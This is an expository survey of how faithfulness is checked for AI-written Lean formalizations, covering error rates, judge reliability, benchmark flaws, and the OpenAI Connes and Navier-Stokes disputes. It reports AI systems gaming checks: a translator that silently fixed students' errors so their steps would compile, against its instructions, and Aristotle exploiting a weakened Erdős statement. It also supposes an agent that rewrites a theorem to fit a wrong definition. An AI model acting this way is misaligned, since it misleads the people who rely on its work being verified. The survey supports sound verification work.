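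The strongest formal test of a definition is a proof that it is equivalent to a second definition. However, the second definition may itself be wrong, and two definitions written by the same AI model may share a misreading. When the test is applied to whole theorems, each direction of the proof must also actually use the statement it assumes. Zhang and colleagues applied this version to 183 pairs of Lean statements. Each pair came from the same sentence and had passed their other checks. They obtained equivalence proofs for 113 pairs. For the other 70, the search ran out of time or attempts, which is little evidence that the statements differ.

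Mohammad and Sheikh check whether a formal theorem matches its prose statement by testing its consequences. They have a language model list claims that should follow from the prose statement and claims that should not, then try to derive each claim from the formal statement in Lean. The method caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements in their benchmark, with 3.0% false alarms, while a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. The benchmark has controlled labels for particular kinds of mistake, such as a dropped hypothesis, and the method looks for those same kinds, so it may do worse on mistakes nobody anticipated.

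Translating a formal statement back into prose works best if the translator has not seen the original text. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent the Lean code and its definitions but not the source, and a person then compares the agent's prose with the source. For a statement from a project on Erdős problem 390, the agent pointed out that two finite sets in it need not be related, and that the case n = 0 was included. *Fyan* (2026) takes a similar precaution in an automated audit. It breaks the source text into parts before any model sees the Lean version, and it hides the comments in the Lean code, since whoever wrote a wrong statement may have described it there as correct.

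Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation must also be faithful, which is as much in question as the faithfulness of the first translation. This is correct, but a mistake in the first translation goes unnoticed only if the back-translation hides it, which is less likely than a mistake in the first translation alone.

### Measured error rates

Several studies from 2026 measured how often formal statements that compile are unfaithful. The results vary a great deal:

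| Author of the statements | Sample | Judges | Found unfaithful | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-5.2 | 198, from four textbooks | Two models, then three people for every rejection | 54 (27%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Aristotle, a prover by Harmonic | 53, from the same books | Three people | 6 (11%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214, from the same books | One model, then two others for every rejection | 1 (0.5%) | Zhang and colleagues |
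| Claude Opus 5.5 | 218, from the same books | One model, then two others for every rejection | 3 (1.4%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 | 95, numerical analysis | One model | 40 (42%) | Meek and colleagues |
| RepoProver | 1,438, combinatorics | One model | 253 (18%) | Meek and colleagues |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the statements that the first judge accepted. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own rejected statements, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes on university textbooks than an agent built on GPT-5.2. The 42% comes from a subject that Mathlib barely covers, where the agents had to write most of the definitions themselves.

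The judges are a large source of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues count a statement as faithful if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both grade it at least 9 out of 10. On the Aristotle sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human experts in 54 of 59 cases, including six outputs that did not compile. Pairs of experts agreed in 76% to 91% of these cases. On 69 difficult statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they agreed in only 70% to 75% of cases, which is only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa between 0.12 and 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

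In the study by Meek and colleagues, a second model judged the statements through a back-translation and agreed with the first judge in 73% to 78% of cases. Two of the authors also graded 20 statements and agreed with the first judge on 18. In the other two cases, the judge had rejected a faithful statement. One of these defined matrices whose powers stay below some constant. The Lean version took the constant as an argument, which is common in Mathlib, and the judge mistook this for an added hypothesis. According to *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026), switching judges can change the measured rate of faithful statements by 25 percentage points or more for some methods.

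As AI systems improve, a judge's rejections also become less informative. Suppose that a share e of the compiled statements is unfaithful, and that the judge wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones and wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct statements and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the statements are wrong, 79% of those it rejects will be wrong, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in practice. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 statements by the two newer models, and the later review found a translation error in only four.

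Two human checks of AI-written textbook libraries reached very different results. *M2F* (2026) reports that a human expert compared its Lean statements with the source text and found nothing to change. Meek and colleagues flagged 25% of 1,864 statements from the same project, but their judge mostly compared them with descriptions that M2F had itself generated, so the figure does not measure how often the statements depart from the books. The other human check concerned a library that Meta announced in spring 2026, based on 26 textbooks. The project had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who went through that book and could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check faithfulness.

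### How compiler feedback hides mistakes

AI agents usually revise a statement until Lean accepts it, which helps but may change the statement's meaning. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agent access to Lean's error messages, the share of statements that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the faithfulness check.

The same process can silently correct a mistake in the source. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and Lean rejected the step because the dimensions did not match. The system then fixed the error to make the step compile, although its instructions were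 to preserve the student's meaning.

Bastounis and colleagues got a similar result when they asked ChatGPT to translate a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem was faithful and true, but the Lean code was no evidence that the user's argument was correct.

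### Benchmarks and open problems

People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth and then had AI models audit it. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean statements. They also found that seven of the published theorems were false as printed because of a missing assumption, usually a trivial one. In one, an inequality cannot hold when a certain quantity equals 1, because its right-hand side contains the logarithm of that quantity, which is then zero. The team fixed all the mistakes before release. By October 2, AI systems had proved 40 of the statements, and nobody had found another error.

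Older benchmarks received less scrutiny. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 statements in miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems, that nobody could prove as written, for example because of missing brackets. It also found others that were much easier than the original problems. *ReForm* (2025) had three annotators assess each statement and found cases in which the Lean version contained the answer contestants were supposed to find. *Discover and Prove* (2026) lists this as one of three recurring flaws in current benchmarks. The other two are weakened goals and added premises that human contestants do not get.

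Mistakes in lists of open problems are harder to notice, because nobody has a proof to compare the statement with. *Formal Conjectures* counted 291 corrected statements in its collection, and Browning and colleagues put the number at 511 by October 2. The project distinguishes three kinds of error: mistakes in translation, informal statements that leave something unsaid, and informal statements that are wrong. It regularly runs AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on each statement and its negation. People then inspect the results, most of which reveal a mistake in the statement.

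The formal statements of several Erdős problems have contained mistakes. In problem 480, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the Lean version required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. The same paper says the AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 by exploiting a version weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody had noticed the weakness until Aristotle found a trivial proof. For problem 124, *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof did not use. Both accounts could be right, because the formal statement may have been too easy even without that hypothesis.

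Formalization can also improve the original question. Erdős problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k and asks whether infinitely many values f(n) have no divisor, other than 1, that is a perfect (k − 2)-th power. After several attempts to state this in Lean, people realized that the problem needed further conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. The informal statement now includes these conditions.

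### The hardness theorem

Bastounis and colleagues summarize one of their theorems as saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The theorem concerns texts like the following. An author chooses a polynomial p with integer coefficients and lets N be the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists.

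They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by their quantifiers, to measure how hard it is to find out whether N exists. A Σ₁ question asks whether some number passes a test that a program can carry out, such as whether a given program stops after some number of steps. A Σ₂ question asks whether there is some n for which every x passes such a test. Each higher level adds another alternation between "some" and "every". Even a machine that could somehow answer every Σ₁ question could not answer every Σ₂ question.

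The existence of N is a Σ₂ question, since it asks for some n such that every choice of x₁, …, xₖ fails to solve the equation. The proof shows that these questions are as hard as any at that level:

1. For any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, and nine unknowns are enough.
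2. If p is that polynomial, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Logicians already knew that deciding this for every program is as hard as any Σ₂ question.

Adding more quantifiers to the definition of N gives texts for every higher level, so no fixed level is enough for a translator that handles all of them.

The theorem assumes a translator that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that none exists. It also assumes that a text about a nonexistent number has no faithful translation. The second assumption is doubtful. Let `B m` mean that the equation for m has no solution. Then a translator can write:

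```lean
theorem identity (r : ℚ)
    (hr : ∃ n : ℕ, IsLeast {m | B m} n ∧ r = 1 / (n + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

A simple program can produce this for any p without determining whether N exists. If the text also claims that N exists, the program can output that claim as a separate theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Finding out whether that theorem is true may be extremely hard, but the difficulty is in the proof, not the translation.

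The example does show a danger for a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its output. Such a system could define N with Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 for the empty set. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. Under the Lean definition, N would be 0 and r would be 1, and Lean would accept the theorem.

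Even with both assumptions, the result has little bearing on reviewing a single statement. It rules out a single program that answers correctly for every polynomial, but a reviewer can settle the example just given with one line of algebra. If Lean's logic proves only true statements of arithmetic, then for some polynomials it can neither prove nor disprove that N exists, and no reviewer who relies on Lean can settle those cases. But a reviewer, unlike the translator in the theorem, may decline to answer and ask the author to prove that N exists.

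Theorem proving has a similar worst-case limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) explains that the set of statements provable in a theory with enough arithmetic is undecidable. Mathematicians and AI systems still prove new theorems all the time.

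## Two disputes over what was proved: Connes rigidity and Navier-Stokes

In August and September 2026, OpenAI released Lean proofs about two problems, the Connes rigidity conjecture and the Navier-Stokes problem. Lean accepted both proofs, but people disagreed about what they established. Each case involves a formal theorem that Lean checked, a manuscript for people to read, and an original problem posed decades earlier. An objection to one of these often does not apply to the other two.

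### Connes's conjecture and OpenAI's counterexample

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a sphere. Mathematicians build the group von Neumann algebra L(G), a larger object, from a group G. They start with sums such as 2g + 3h, where g and h are members of G and the coefficients are complex numbers. They multiply these sums using the group's multiplication, and then include certain limits of these sums.

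The algebra may lose information about the group. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 with addition modulo 4 form a different group from the four pairs of bits with addition that never carries. In the first group, it takes four 1s to sum to 0, while in the second, any pair of bits added to itself gives (0, 0). But both algebras consist of four copies of the complex numbers, so the algebra doesn't determine which group it came from.

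Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra of a countably infinite group determines the group if the group has two properties. The first is ICC (infinite conjugacy classes), which means that every member g except the identity has infinitely many different conjugates hgh⁻¹. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), which concerns the group's actions by rotations and reflections on spaces that may have infinitely many dimensions. It means that the group has a finite set of members such that, in any of these actions, if those members hardly move some vector of length 1, then the whole group leaves some nonzero vector fixed. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, traces the conjecture to a 1982 paper.

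OpenAI announced a disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture on August 1 as one of ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. The chapter on Connes describes an infinite family of ICC groups with property (T). No two of the groups are isomorphic (the same up to renaming their elements), but they all have the same von Neumann algebra.

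The construction resembles the example with four elements. As Zhou explains, it combines one group H with each of two commutative groups, D₁ and D₂, on which H acts. The resulting algebra depends on how H moves the points of a probability space built from D₁ or D₂, but not on how those points add. The two algebras can therefore be the same even though addition carries in one case and not in the other. To tell the groups apart, OpenAI chose an H in which no member except the identity returns to the identity when repeated. Every member of finite order in a combined group then comes from D₁ or D₂. D₂ has members of order four and D₁ has none, so the combined groups are not isomorphic. Variations on this pair give the rest of the family.

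### Objections to the definitions

J. L. Nielsen objected to definitions in OpenAI's Lean code. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes her later objections to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Definitions are a sensible place to look for problems in the Connes proof.

Without property (T), the theorem would not be new. The permutations of the natural numbers that move only finitely many numbers form an ICC group, and so do the even permutations among them. The two groups are not isomorphic, but results that F. J. Murray and John von Neumann proved in the 1940s imply that they have the same algebra. Neither group has property (T), but if a definition of property (T) accidentally admitted every group, an AI system could use this pair to prove a "counterexample".

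Leaving out one condition would be enough. This outline is an illustration and does not come from OpenAI's code:

```lean
def PropertyT (G : Type) [Group G] : Prop :=
  ∃ K : Finset G, ∃ ε > 0, ∀ π : UnitaryRep G,
    (∃ v : π.Space, ‖v‖ = 1 ∧ ∀ g ∈ K, ‖π g v - v‖ < ε) →
      ∃ w : π.Space, ∀ g, π g w = w
```

The last line should also require w ≠ 0. The zero vector never moves, so every group satisfies the definition as written.

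Other definitions look wrong but are correct. Suppose an author adds w ≠ 0 but lets K and ε depend on the representation π (a particular action of the group). This version is equivalent to the original, even though the same change in the order of quantifiers made the definition of a bounded sequence wrong. If the original version fails, then for every K and ε there is a representation with a nearly fixed vector and no nonzero fixed vector. The direct sum of these representations also has no nonzero fixed vector, but it has a nearly fixed vector for every K and ε, so the changed version fails too.

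A critic of a Lean definition therefore needs to find a group on which it disagrees with the textbook definition, or a standard fact that fails for the Lean version. Showing that the two definitions are stated differently is not enough.

The company noze examined OpenAI's repository on the day of its release. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the main files contain no `sorry`, extra axioms or native evaluation. An index gives the exact name and location of twelve main theorems, but it lists the review status as "agent-reviewed". OpenAI wrote that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

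The best evidence about the conjecture is a different counterexample by Zhou, which does not use OpenAI's definitions. He had a draft by July 27, five days before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol and a system of AI research agents found most of the construction under his guidance, and he then revised and checked the argument. He keeps H and the commutative group fixed and changes only how H acts. His proof is an ordinary written one that uses the standard definitions, although he checked selected parts in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, lists a formalization of his counterexample but labels it conditional.

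Connes's original conjecture is therefore false even if someone finds a mistake in OpenAI's definitions. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* already describes it in the past tense. But Zhou's paper gives only one pair of groups, so it does not confirm OpenAI's infinite family. A successful objection to the definitions could still affect that stronger claim.

Neither result settles a narrower conjecture about lattices, which are certain discrete groups inside continuous groups of symmetries. Both counterexamples contain an infinite commutative normal subgroup, which the lattices in the narrower conjecture cannot have. Lattices were Connes's main examples, and Zhou notes that specialists had come to see the original conjecture as too broad.

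### The human audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed human-written assessments of all ten results. On August 27 their collection had 23 documents, 18 of which assessed particular chapters of OpenAI's manuscript. They do not claim to have reconstructed the ten proofs, and they warn that the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviews.

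They record how much each reviewer checked. They call a problem a confirmed error only if a reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid step or a counterexample. If a necessary step lacks sufficient justification, they call it an unresolved gap. A missing calculation that a reader can supply without changing the claim is an expository omission. They record the verification as incomplete when a reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way. They also ask about reviewers' use of AI, and leave a report unclassified if the records do not show it.

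No confirmed error in a main result remained. The following table shows what the reviews left open:

| Result | Reviews | Remaining reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | 2 | Reviewers did not rederive every analytic estimate |
| Binary and spherical codes | 2 | Some steps in representation theory need a specialist |
| Non-sofic groups | 2 | Imported results and nested parameters need careful matching |
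| Connes rigidity | 1 | Only one review |
| Computing the permanent | 3 | How much of the method is new |
| Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | Only one review, which withdrew its objection |
| Closest vector problem | 2 | Some calculations are very compressed |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several analytic steps remain unchecked |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | 1 | Only one review |
| Extremal graph theory | 2 | One optimization needs a full derivation |

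The withdrawn objection concerned a formula for the probability of failure. The manuscript marks failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. The reviewer therefore read the formula as a probability of success and found what looked like a serious mistake. The criticism was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one OpenAI wrote.

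One of the two reviews of the Ehrhart chapter calls for minor revisions. The other calls for major ones, because the text passes too quickly over limits and over the conditions that its positivity arguments need. Neither review gives a counterexample. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem even if the manuscript has a gap, but a gap would matter to anyone who wants to learn the argument or reuse part of it.

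Sienicki and Sienicki also compare several kinds of outside evidence. Later papers on non-sofic groups reuse OpenAI's method, so their authors had to work through it. For the closest vector problem, Z. Song proved a stronger hardness theorem, raising the factor from n^(1/400) to n^(1/8 − ε). Song's theorem implies OpenAI's weaker bound if both papers define the problem the same way. J. Liu's work on the Ehrhart conjecture determines when equality holds, but this does not check the proof of the inequality. An entry in a reference work shows only that its editors have noticed the result.

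The audit has its own weaknesses. Its authors organized the review project and wrote some of the material they assess, including the report on quantum parallel repetition. They disclose this and their use of generative AI to help write and check the article. The audit usefully records what people had examined by late August, but it does not assess theorem by theorem whether the Lean definitions are faithful. The repository it covers specifies Lean 4.32.0, which predates the July kernel fixes, so anyone who repeats the check should use a newer kernel.

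### What OpenAI proved about Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the velocity at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0.

The first equation balances the fluid's acceleration against friction, pressure and the force. The second is the condition that the fluid does not compress. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that it develops a singularity after a finite time.

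The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Charles Fefferman's official description offers four statements, any one of which would solve the problem. Two say that a smooth solution always exists when f is zero, either in ordinary infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. The other two say that smooth solutions can fail to exist, and these allow a force. For infinite space, the statement is:

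> For some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, both fading rapidly at large distances, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

The force must also fade over time. It must stay smooth even when the flow breaks down, so nobody can create the singularity simply by making the force infinite.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved blow-up in three dimensions with a smooth outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the agents took 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalize and check it in Lean. The proof constructs a flow that breaks down and also shows that any two flows with the same start and the same force must be identical for as long as both exist. Without this second result, another flow with the same start and force might stay smooth.

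Independent checkers have accepted the Lean proof. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built. He says the proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long.

### Whether the theorem answers the Clay problem

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that OpenAI's construction addresses the versions with a force, while most people who mention the Navier-Stokes problem mean the versions without one. A blow-up without a force would also prove the corresponding statement with a force, because zero is a permitted force. But a blow-up with a force does not prove the statement without one, since OpenAI's theorem could be true even if flows without a force always stay smooth.

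Both descriptions of the result are therefore defensible. Quanta Magazine wrote that it resolves a Millennium Prize Problem, and OpenAI's Jacob Tsimerman said the same in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. Their description fits the problem's official wording, which includes the versions with a force. But the theorem does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, and many mathematicians care more about that question. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

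Researchers are still working on the case without a force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out criteria for searching for a blow-up in this case and cites OpenAI's result. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) gives conditions under which a flow stays smooth, and examines whether they are consistent with a blow-up caused by a force.

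### A manuscript and a Lean proof that differ

In October, Bastounis and colleagues argued that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its 166-page manuscript. They accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the manuscript is wrong, but they argue that checking one proof gives no evidence that the other is correct. They give two detailed examples.

The first is an estimate for an equation NG = F on a two-dimensional torus, a surface whose opposite edges join up. F is a known function with average zero, G is the unknown function with average zero, and N measures the rate of change in one fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions are:

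- Manuscript: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C′‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The manuscript makes the stronger claim because it controls G with one fewer derivative of F. Bastounis and colleagues found that the several related estimates in the Lean files all use five extra derivatives.

The manuscript's version is nevertheless correct, and its short proof is easy to check:

1. Split F into waves, each with a frequency k, a pair of whole numbers. Solving for G divides each wave by a number that may be small, but this costs at most a factor of about 1 + |k|.
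2. Taking m derivatives of G costs a further factor of about |k|^m.
3. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m + 4).
4. Multiplying these factors gives (1 + |k|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is below −2.

The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets the exponent −4, which also works. This mismatch gives no reason to doubt the manuscript.

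Their second example comes from the proof that two flows with the same start and force are identical. Let w be the difference between the flows. The argument has to limit how much the pressure contributes near the edge of a ball of radius R, where R is at least 1. In the two bounds below, A measures how rapidly w varies in the ball, and B measures the size of w there:

- Manuscript: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]
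- Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare, since only the second contains A. The manuscript's proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators and an inequality that relates the size of a function to its derivatives. This was probably to save work, because a formal proof cannot rely on a citation. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time, while the manuscript allows exceptions at a negligible set of times.

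The two bounds seem interchangeable for their purpose. By a standard inequality, B is at most a constant times (A + 1/R), so either bound is at most a constant times (1 + A^(3/2))/R. In the usual energy argument, friction contributes a term proportional to A² with the opposite sign. That term absorbs A^(3/2), and what remains shrinks to zero as R grows.

OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, told the newspaper that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. The two sides therefore agree about the theorem and largely agree about the mismatch, but they differ over how much the mismatch matters.

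OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of the "results" in the manuscripts. That description covers a formal proof that differs from the manuscript's, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Lean had checked the manuscript line by line. The critics are right that Lean had not. Their title accurately describes the problem by referring to correct natural-language proofs, but headlines suggesting that the Navier-Stokes theorem itself is in doubt are inaccurate.

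The manuscript still needs human review because people hope to learn from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but struggled to read it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. If a lemma in the manuscript were wrong, Lean's check of the theorem would not protect someone who used that lemma elsewhere. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but have made only a preliminary examination.

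### Tests that could have come earlier

The Connes dispute was about definitions, and a few extra theorems in OpenAI's repository could have answered much of it on the first day. One would state that the group of finite permutations described above does not have property (T) under the Lean definition, which would rule out any definition broad enough to include the old examples. Another would state that a standard example, such as the group of 3 × 3 integer matrices with determinant 1, does have the property, which would rule out any definition too narrow to include it. Someone outside OpenAI could also write the definitions independently and ask for a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

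For the Clay problem, the corresponding test is to have people who have not seen OpenAI's code write Fefferman's statement in Lean, then use Comparator to check the submitted proof against it. A pass would confirm that the theorem has the right conditions on the force, the starting velocity and the energy. It would not settle whether the version with a force is more interesting than the version without one.

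A table matching each lemma in the manuscript to a Lean theorem would have exposed the two mismatched estimates before publication. Making this comparison need not take long. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra the number of a suspect estimate, it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes, although checking its answer by hand took much more work.

Some authors now publish this information themselves. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that lists the Lean declaration for each written statement and notes any difference in form. For example, one lemma requires each point of a graph to have at least 7 connections in Lean but only 5 on paper, and the paper explains that all its graphs have more. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) has a simpler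 notice, which states that Lean has verified both parts of the main theorem but that the formal proof follows the written one only at some steps.

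## How large AI-written developments are reviewed

A person who wants to know what a theorem establishes needs to read only its statement and the definitions that give the statement its meaning, which together form the audit surface. The kernel checks the proof, so the person doesn't have to read it. The audit surface may fit on a page even if the proof runs to millions of lines.

### Computing the audit surface

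A program can find the audit surface with the same kind of search as an axiom audit, but it starts from the statement and ignores the proof. For a structure, it goes through the types of its fields. It can skip proofs inside definitions, because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. The search stops at names from a library that the reviewer already trusts, usually Mathlib.

Here is an outline of a proof of Fermat's theorem that a prime is the sum of two squares if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, as in 13 = 4 + 9:

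```lean
def SumOfTwoSquares (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ a b : ℕ, n = a ^ 2 + b ^ 2

-- used only in the proof
structure GaussInt where
  re : ℤ
  im : ℤ
def gaussNorm (z : GaussInt) : ℤ := z.re ^ 2 + z.im ^ 2
-- ... many lemmas about GaussInt and gaussNorm ...

theorem two_squares (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p % 4 = 1) :
    SumOfTwoSquares p := ...
```

The proof uses Gaussian integers, which are the numbers x + yi where x and y are integers. The search goes from `two_squares` to `SumOfTwoSquares` and a few Mathlib notions, such as primes and remainders. It never reaches `GaussInt` or `gaussNorm`. If the author had typed a minus sign instead of a plus in `gaussNorm`, some lemmas would fail. But any finished proof the kernel accepted would still prove `two_squares`, because the statement does not depend on `gaussNorm`.

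Gauss, an AI system by Math Inc, had just formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem when Rute (2025) proposed a review procedure in *Checking large AI generated projects*. The theorem's statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. Rute suggested copying the main theorem and its definitions into a template, without the proofs, and inspecting the template by hand. Software would then recheck the whole project and compare it with the template.

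He also asked whether a reviewer can trust Mathlib's definitions blindly. A reviewer could trace each definition back to notions that many theorems already use. Another option is to prove theorems that only the intended notion can satisfy, as people did in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier human-led formalization.

### Why a library needs more review

Later authors can use any definition in a library to state new theorems. Suppose the file above has the wrong sign in `gaussNorm` and someone else imports it. Lean will then accept a theorem that the norm of 1 + i is 1² − 1² = 0, when the correct norm is 1² + 1² = 2. The mistake did no harm to `two_squares`, but it makes the new theorem misleading.

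Reviewers of a library have to check every definition that other files can use. Authors can reduce the number by marking helper definitions as private, but many definitions remain. A person who spent one minute on each of Mathlib's 135,000 definitions would need 2,250 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

### Mathlib's review and AI-written code

Many people have shared the work of reviewing Mathlib over many years. A correct definition may still be unsuitable for the library. For example, a definition of limits only for sequences of real numbers would be correct, but it would not cover functions or sequences of points in the plane. Mathlib's `Filter.Tendsto` covers all of these, so authors can prove a fact about limits once and use it in all these cases.

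Human review also catches problems that automated checks miss. In a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute said that some false proofs from DeepSeek's prover would apparently have passed Mathlib's automated checks under Lean 4.9.0, but not its review process.

The objections to AI-written contributions are mostly about quality and reviewers' time. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) wrote that most maintainers seemed "kind of horrified" by the idea of letting AI write Mathlib, and asked what exactly the problem was. He needed many facts about elliptic curves for his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and progress was slow. He thought AI tools could probably supply them, but in poorly written code with proofs ten times as long as necessary.

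Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed sending large AI-written developments to a separate library called "merely-true". According to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, this library would require its contents to be proved but would have no requirements on duplication, generality or documentation. Tau Ceti has stricter standards but also keeps its code separate, and its developers do not submit it to Mathlib. A Mathlib contributor may adapt a piece of it and submit the result, which then goes through Mathlib's usual review.

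Separating the libraries seems sensible, at least for definitions, because changing a definition may break every theorem that uses it. A long proof is a nuisance, but someone can replace it later without affecting any other file.

### AI reviewers with open rubrics

In Tau Ceti, people write roadmaps that set out which mathematics to formalize, and other people review them. AI agents then write the code, and AI reviewers judge each proposed change. The reviewers follow public rubrics, written by people, that cover matters such as correctness, generality, naming and documentation. Under these rubrics, they must look for wrong formalizations, vacuous statements and difficulties that the author has moved elsewhere instead of solving.

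A change can add at most 3,000 lines. Each review ends in a verdict to approve the change, request revisions or block it. The author can revise the code or dispute a comment, then ask for another review. Anyone can run the same review with their own AI subscription, so outsiders can check whether a verdict is repeatable. The developers are also building a way for people and AI systems to judge reviews produced by different models or under different rubrics against each other.

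The developers say that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but expect confidence to grow as authors prove more theorems about them and connect them to other parts of mathematics. This work would probably expose the wrong sign in `gaussNorm`, because someone would eventually try to prove that every nonzero Gaussian integer has a positive norm. But an agent that failed to prove this might change the theorem to fit the definition. Later theorems are good evidence that a definition is correct only if their statements come from somewhere else, such as a textbook or a roadmap.

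### Palomar and Prove2Me

In August 2026, Terence Tao announced Palomar, a registry of mathematical results proved in Lean. In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, he explains that people who are not Lean experts have trouble determining what a repository proves. They have to check the proofs, the axioms and whether the formal statements match the informal claims. Tao's warning about AI-written proofs of Erdős problems that prove a claim on a technicality concerns the last check.

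Palomar makes this check easier by limiting the challenge file to 1,000 lines. Every definition in the file must have a written explanation. The file may import only Lean's own library, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and the computer science library CSLib. Palomar prominently flags imports from the last two because they add to what a reader must trust. The proof itself may use any other code if the submitter specifies the exact version. Palomar then runs comparator with two additional kernels, nanoda and con-ron.

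Submitters to Palomar must also declare how they used automation, what review the work has had and how the result relates to published sources. Palomar publishes the exact statement with review comments, according to Lean FRO. Its documentation warns that passing the automated checks does not show that the statement is faithful to its source or that the result is new or important.

The developer of SafeVerify runs a similar registry for AI-written projects. GasStationManager (2026), in *Updates*, describes a feature that lets human experts sign off on the specifications. He concedes that a registry could become messy without a common set of definitions, since two projects may define the same notion differently.

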